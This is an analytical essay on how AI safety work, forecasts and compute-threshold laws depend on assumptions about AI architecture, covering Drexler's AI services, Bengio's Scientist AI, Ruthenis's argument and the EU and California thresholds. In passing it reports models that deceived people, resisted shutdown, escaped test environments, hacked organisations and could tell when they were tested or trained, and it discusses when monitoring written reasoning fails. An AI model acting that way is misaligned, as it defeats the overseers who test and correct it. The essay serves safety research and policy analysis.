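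Surveys that ask experts only for a date or a single probability don't show how much each forecast depends on current methods. Two experts could both give a 49% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030, and both treat the routes as independent, yet disagree about which route is likely to succeed. One might give current methods a 40% chance and a new method 15.5%, while the other gives current methods 10% and a new method 43%. If current methods then turn out not to work, the first expert's forecast should fall to about 16%, but the second's only to 43%. To distinguish these experts, a survey would have to ask how likely current methods are to succeed, and how likely another method is to succeed if they don't.

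## What do safety work and law risk by assuming one architecture?

Safety researchers and legislators can't correct a wrong assumption about AI architecture as quickly as a forecaster can publish a new forecast, because they have built monitoring tools, safety arguments and statutes on that assumption. They usually assume a whole system design rather than just an architecture, in which one large model learns to predict text, then learns to act through reinforcement learning, and works as an agent, meaning a system that plans and carries out steps towards a goal by itself.

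### Services instead of one agent

Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* argued that very high capability could come from a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task and stops. He called this "comprehensive AI services". Writers on AI risk had mostly imagined advanced AI as a single agent that pursues goals and rewrites itself to become more capable. Drexler reasoned that if AI can take over human tasks one by one, it can also take over the tasks that make up AI research, such as suggesting designs, testing them and monitoring the results. Progress in AI would then speed up further progress without any system modifying itself. Because the services would include building new services, the collection could eventually cover almost anything people want done.

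Drexler uses translation as an example of how a system can have broad knowledge without broad goals. A superhuman translator would benefit from knowing psychology, history and chemistry, but its job ends when it outputs the translated text. He expected that training it to be accurate and use little computation would make it spend that computation only on translating.

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) describes a way to build such specialists. Developers would compress a capable system to the smallest version that can still learn, which removes most of its knowledge of the world. They would then teach each copy only what its speciality requires, so a system that designs hypersonic aircraft would learn nothing about politics. Drexler also warns that people could assemble a risky system from safe parts.

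In 2023, Drexler thought the general picture in his 2019 report fitted reality quite well, because language models had broad knowledge without goals of their own and people used them mostly for particular tasks. But he acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems, whereas a single general model could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He also conceded that language models significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a unified agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had expected, and that language models could readily act out the worst kinds of agent behaviour because they can imitate people.

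Developers have since moved further from his proposal. For example, the K2 Team merged its five specialist models, which is close to the reverse of what he recommended.

Drexler had expected little demand for risky, self-modifying agents, since services could supply the same value. But in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on agents that can plan and act across almost all human tasks. Customers want such agents because someone who needs a large program repaired can hand over the whole job instead of dividing it into services and checking each one. Someone with an open-ended goal, such as making money, may not even know which services to ask for.

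Companies build agents because there is demand for them, but that doesn't mean services couldn't do as much. Many agents already call tools and other models, so they are partly collections of services. In practice, agents and services differ in how long the system chooses its own next steps before a person checks it.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but not act. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and a second part would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. They foresee using it to speed up human science, check the actions that agents propose, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

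*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train the predictor. An ordinary language model learns to continue human texts, so it may also pick up human drives and habits such as flattery. Scientist AI's training data would record most texts as events, such as "author A claimed X", and the predictor would separately estimate whether X is true. Training would also never reward a prediction for what happens after its release. Otherwise, a system that forecasts elections might learn to influence them so that its forecasts come true.

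*AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent checks. For example, if an agent proposed installing a software patch, the predictor would forecast the likely consequences. In Bengio and colleagues' design, separate code would block the installation if the estimated risk of harm was too high.

Their main mathematical result concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one likely to lead to a specified serious harm even with this safeguard in place:

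$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Suppose we group all possible predictors by their score on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If at most one in a billion predictors in each group is dangerous and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

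Those numbers are invented, and the paper doesn't measure the real ones. Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false assurances, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training doesn't reward such coordination. Training does find good predictors, which are also extremely rare among random networks, so rarity alone isn't reassuring. They therefore compare predictors that score equally well, and their case depends on whether training happens to favour the dangerous ones over the harmless ones.

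The result doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built around the predictor. The paper also specifies what converting the training data must achieve, but gives no algorithm for doing it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) raises a problem for honesty-based designs in general. Developers can reward true answers, but they can't directly reward answers that match what the model believes. A capable model's honest answers may all be true in training, yet a model rewarded for true answers may still be dishonest on unfamiliar questions. Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly addresses this problem, because a network could hold beliefs that it can't put into words.

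Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its safety result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and mentions proposed experiments to test them. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (September 2026) gives the amount in Canadian dollars. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional book excerpt from November, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

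Until then, Scientist AI is only a proposal, and nobody knows how many resources it would need to match a language model's accuracy. It may not need a new architecture, because its predictor could be a transformer trained with a different objective and different data. Someone who looked only for alternatives to the transformer could therefore miss it.

### Do today's models tell us about later ones?

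Much experimental work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers intend, uses language models because they are the most capable systems available. Ruthenis (2023) argued in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that this work reveals very little about the systems people fear.

Those fears concern agents that understand the world and plan towards goals as people do, but far more capably. Some researchers had argued that language models don't secretly plot. Ruthenis agreed, but concluded that language models are a different kind of system, not that planning agents would be safe. In this view, the properties that make language models safe also limit what they can do, so researchers who remove the limits will remove the safety too.

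Ruthenis mainly worries that nobody will notice when a safety argument stops applying. A developer might correctly conclude that current models are safe, then find a small change to the architecture that overcomes one of their weaknesses. The developer would still think of the new system as a language model and not realise that the safety argument depended on the part that changed.

The best reply came from a commenter who accepted a weaker version of the claim, that good behaviour by ordinary chatbots is little evidence about much more powerful systems. But the commenter argued that researchers can also run careful experiments on "model organisms", models that they deliberately give a flaw such as deceptiveness, to learn how the flaw arises and whether their methods detect it. The commenter also saw about a 15% chance that AI could automate research while still having to write down any serious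 planning in words, in which case much of what researchers learn from current models would carry over. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate but mostly stood by it.

Existence proofs support the commenter, but only when they show that a failure is possible. If a model deceives its testers, then at least one design can do so, and researchers can study how it happened, but finding a model that never deceives anyone proves almost nothing about other designs.

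Evidence since 2023 makes it hard to maintain that language models are a wholly different kind of system. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models deceived people or resisted being shut down, and Be Giant mentions models that escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. Ruthenis had written that language models would remain safe from world-ending accidents even at a thousand times the size, as long as the training setup stayed the same. Developers then changed the setup by adding large-scale reinforcement learning but went on calling the results language models, which is close to the mistake Ruthenis warned about.

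### Which methods would survive a new design?

Safety methods differ in how much they depend on a system's design.

| Method | What it relies on | What a new design could require |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Inputs and outputs | New runs of the same tests |
| Study of the network's internals | Tools fitted to a particular network | Refitted or entirely new tools |
| Reading written reasoning | Important reasoning that takes place in words | A different method, if the reasoning no longer appears in words |

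Behavioural tests depend least on a system's design. AISI could run its simulated network attacks on any system that can issue commands, whatever its architecture. The earlier results wouldn't carry over, though, and testers would have to learn how to get the new system to perform at its best. Good behaviour is also weaker evidence when a model can tell it is being tested, as Bengio and colleagues say some models now can.

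Researchers study a network's internals by recording the signals that pass through it and looking for patterns that correspond to, say, a false statement. General techniques, such as training a small classifier on the signals, could work on any network, but the classifier has to be retrained for each one. Tools that trace which earlier tokens an attention layer draws on have no exact counterpart for a layer with a fixed-size state.

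Findings about models' internals may also be specific to the models studied. In a LawZero experiment, models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal signals. They could also learn to tell random noise from dropout, a technique used in training that switches some signals off. This raises the possibility that a model could recognise when it is being trained. The experiment's models didn't include a text diffusion model, for example, so a developer of one couldn't assume that it would have or lack these abilities.

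Reading a model's written reasoning depends most on design, because it works only if the system does its important reasoning in words. Theory gives some support for expecting this, since the limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass forces it to write out its steps on long problems. Another commenter on Ruthenis's post pointed out that much the same applies to Mamba. Replacing most attention layers with linear ones, as in Kimi K3, would therefore disrupt some tools for studying a model's internals but leave the written reasoning in place. A network that could carry long reasoning forward in its internal signals might leave no written reasoning to read. Even in current models, the written steps don't always determine the answer.

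### Where the law draws the line

To put extra duties on the most capable AI models without burdening every developer, the EU and California both chose to identify those models by training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A Californian law in force since January 2026 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. At $1 per $10^{18}$ operations, the two thresholds correspond to $10 million and $100 million of computation.

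Both thresholds make sense only if training works roughly as it does now, though neither mentions transformers. Capability has to rise with training compute at a fairly stable rate. Most of the computation behind an ability has to happen during training rather than use. The ability also has to belong to one model, because the laws count operations for each model separately.

Compute thresholds also rely on an assumption that past successes can't prove. If the first model with some dangerous ability took $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train, a threshold just below that figure works only if no system could gain that ability with much less compute.

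Suppose that the compute needed for this ability falls threefold each year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of recent progress in algorithms.

| Years after the first model | Training compute needed | California ($10^{26}$) | EU ($10^{25}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.0 \times 10^{26}$ | Above | Above |
| 1 | $6.7 \times 10^{25}$ | Below | Above |
| 2 | $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ | Below | Above |
| 3 | $7.4 \times 10^{24}$ | Below | Below |

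If the compute needed starts at $C_0$, it falls to the threshold $T$ after $\ln(C_0/T)/\ln 3$ years. That is about eight months for California's threshold and two years and nine months for the EU's.

More compute at run time can make this happen sooner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer who spends 30 times as much computation on each task can train with a tenth as much. A model trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations could then match the first one immediately. That amount is already below California's threshold, and the training compute needed would fall to the EU's threshold after about eight months.

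Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often someone needs the ability. If a task takes $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations with the larger model, the smaller one needs an extra $5.8 \times 10^{16}$. After about 3 billion tasks, these extra operations would equal the $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ saved in training. A company with millions of customers might still prefer the larger model, but someone who needs the ability a few thousand times would not.

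K2-Horizon is a capable model that falls below both thresholds. Counting only active parameters, the estimate $6ND$ gives about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations for the first training stage of its largest model. Even if the later stages doubled this, the total would be less than half the EU threshold. GPT-4, a much weaker model from 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, which is above the EU threshold. The estimate for K2-Horizon excludes the training of the two models whose demonstrations it learned from.

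Other designs would fit the thresholds even less well. Ten services trained with $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations each would together use five times the EU threshold, but none would reach it alone. The low-compute design that Byrnes expects would use about 1/500 of the threshold.

Compute thresholds are still useful for the existing route. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before they start it, and a small company can tell that the rules don't apply to it. A capability test offers neither advantage. As long as new abilities first appear in the largest models, a threshold will also catch the first models with them, as it does in the table. This gives governments some warning, even if later models with the same abilities fall below the threshold.

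The European Commission can also change its threshold as algorithms improve, or put a model in the stricter category for other reasons, such as its benchmark results or number of users. Under California's law, a state agency will recommend updates every year from 2027, but until the legislature acts on them, a model below $10^{26}$ isn't a frontier model under that law, whatever it can do. In both places, someone has to notice the problem first, and developers below the threshold have to report much less.

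### What would hedging cost?

Responding to these gaps by concentrating on designs that nobody has built would neglect systems that already exist. If a legislature waited for a measure valid for every possible design, there would be no special rules in the meantime for models like Claude Mythos Preview, with the attack skills AISI found. Reading a model's reasoning is also worth doing now, even if a later design makes it impossible.

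How much effort to spend on other routes depends mainly on how likely they are. Suppose the first dangerous system is four times as likely to come from current methods as from a new one, roughly the ratio in the invented forecast for 2030. Suppose also that the benefit of safety work on each route grows with the square root of the effort, because researchers get the easiest results first. If $x$ is the share of effort spent on current methods and $y$ the share spent on others, the best split satisfies

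$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{x}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{y}},$$

so $x$ is 16 times $y$. About 94% of the effort should go to current methods and 6% to others. Setting aside that 6% reduces the benefit for current methods by only 3%.

If researchers achieve half as much per hour on designs they can't yet examine, the best share of work for those designs falls to 3%. If both routes are equally likely and work on them is equally productive, the share rises to half. Someone as sure as Byrnes that language models will fail should put almost all their effort into other designs. Because of its square root, the model always gives both routes some work, so it can't show whether to hedge at all.

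Some hedges against a change in architecture are easier to justify because they also help with current systems. For example, developers could list the properties that each safety argument relies on, such as reasoning in words, and repeat the relevant tests whenever a change affects one of them. That would guard against the mistake in Ruthenis's scenario.

Legislators could keep the compute threshold and add a second trigger based on tested abilities. This would be more expensive, since testing 1,000 models a year at $50,000 each would cost $50 million. Most of those models would probably be harmless. A cheap first test could reduce the cost, but it would miss abilities that take more effort to bring out.

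If Scientist AI works, the money spent on it could pay off even if companies never stop building agents. Its first planned use, according to Be Giant, is to monitor agents such as Claude and Gemini.
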